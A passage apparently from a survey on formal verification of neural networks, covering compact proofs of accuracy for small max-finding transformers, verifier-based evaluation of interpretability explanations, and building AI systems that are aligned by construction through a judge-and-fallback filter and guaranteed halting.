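In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove statements about the networks themselves. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to test them all.

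The weights show that each model attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. This explanation allows shorter proofs of a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs. Where the explanation does not account for part of the network, the proof assumes that this part takes the values that would lower accuracy the most.

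The following table gives the average results for three of their 102 proof methods.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than the first because it uses only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It then derives a bound for all other sequences from these.

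A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on almost 800,000 inputs, so it does not prove that a model is equivalent to the maximum function. The models' actual accuracy averages 99.92%, or about 13,000 errors each, even though the explanation of how they work is largely correct. A few thousand random tests would estimate accuracy much more precisely than the 95.3% guarantee does, with a small risk of being wrong.

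The proofs are more useful as a test of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A more faithful explanation should therefore give a better bound or a shorter proof. The paper lists two follow-up studies that use this approach, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues.

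Unexplained noise is the main obstacle to applying this to larger models. Even if the noise in each component is small in practice, a proof has to assume that it combines in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case error can grow quickly from one component to the next, until the proof guarantees almost nothing.

### Building systems from proven parts

One can design a system so that a proof is available from the start, instead of analysing a finished model. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for AI safety. It defines a model as aligned if a given judge function approves its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary models. But if one starts with parts that provably have the property and combines them only in ways that provably preserve it,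 every resulting system has the property.

The same approach works for equivalence. If each part of a program is provably equivalent to its replacement, a designer can replace every part without changing what the program computes. The method will not produce every system with the desired property, for the same reason that no proof system proves the equivalence of every equivalent pair, but a designer needs only one such system.

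The main example is a filter. The system runs a model that always halts and passes its output to the judge. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a fallback answer that the judge is known to approve. The system is therefore aligned by construction, whatever the model outputs.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The fallback answer may also make the system less useful. If the goal is equivalence with a reference model, a judge that compares each output with the reference's has to run the reference every time, so there is no benefit to using the other model. A filter makes more sense when checking an answer is much easier than finding one and "no answer" is an acceptable fallback.

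Loops can break the guarantee. A language model may never produce its end marker, leaving the judge nothing to evaluate. Limiting the number of tokens solves this, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever, and a judge that approves each reply separately has not approved what the agent does as a whole. One proposal is therefore that the whole system should always reach a final state within a limited number of steps.

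They say that guaranteed halting does not make a system aligned, but does make its alignment and other properties decidable. The claim about decidability holds if inputs have at most L bits, because an algorithm can then run the system on every input. If inputs can have any length, the single-pass transformers and state-space models described earlier are counterexamples, because they always halt, yet no algorithm can decide whether a given one rejects every input that contains a suspicious symbol.
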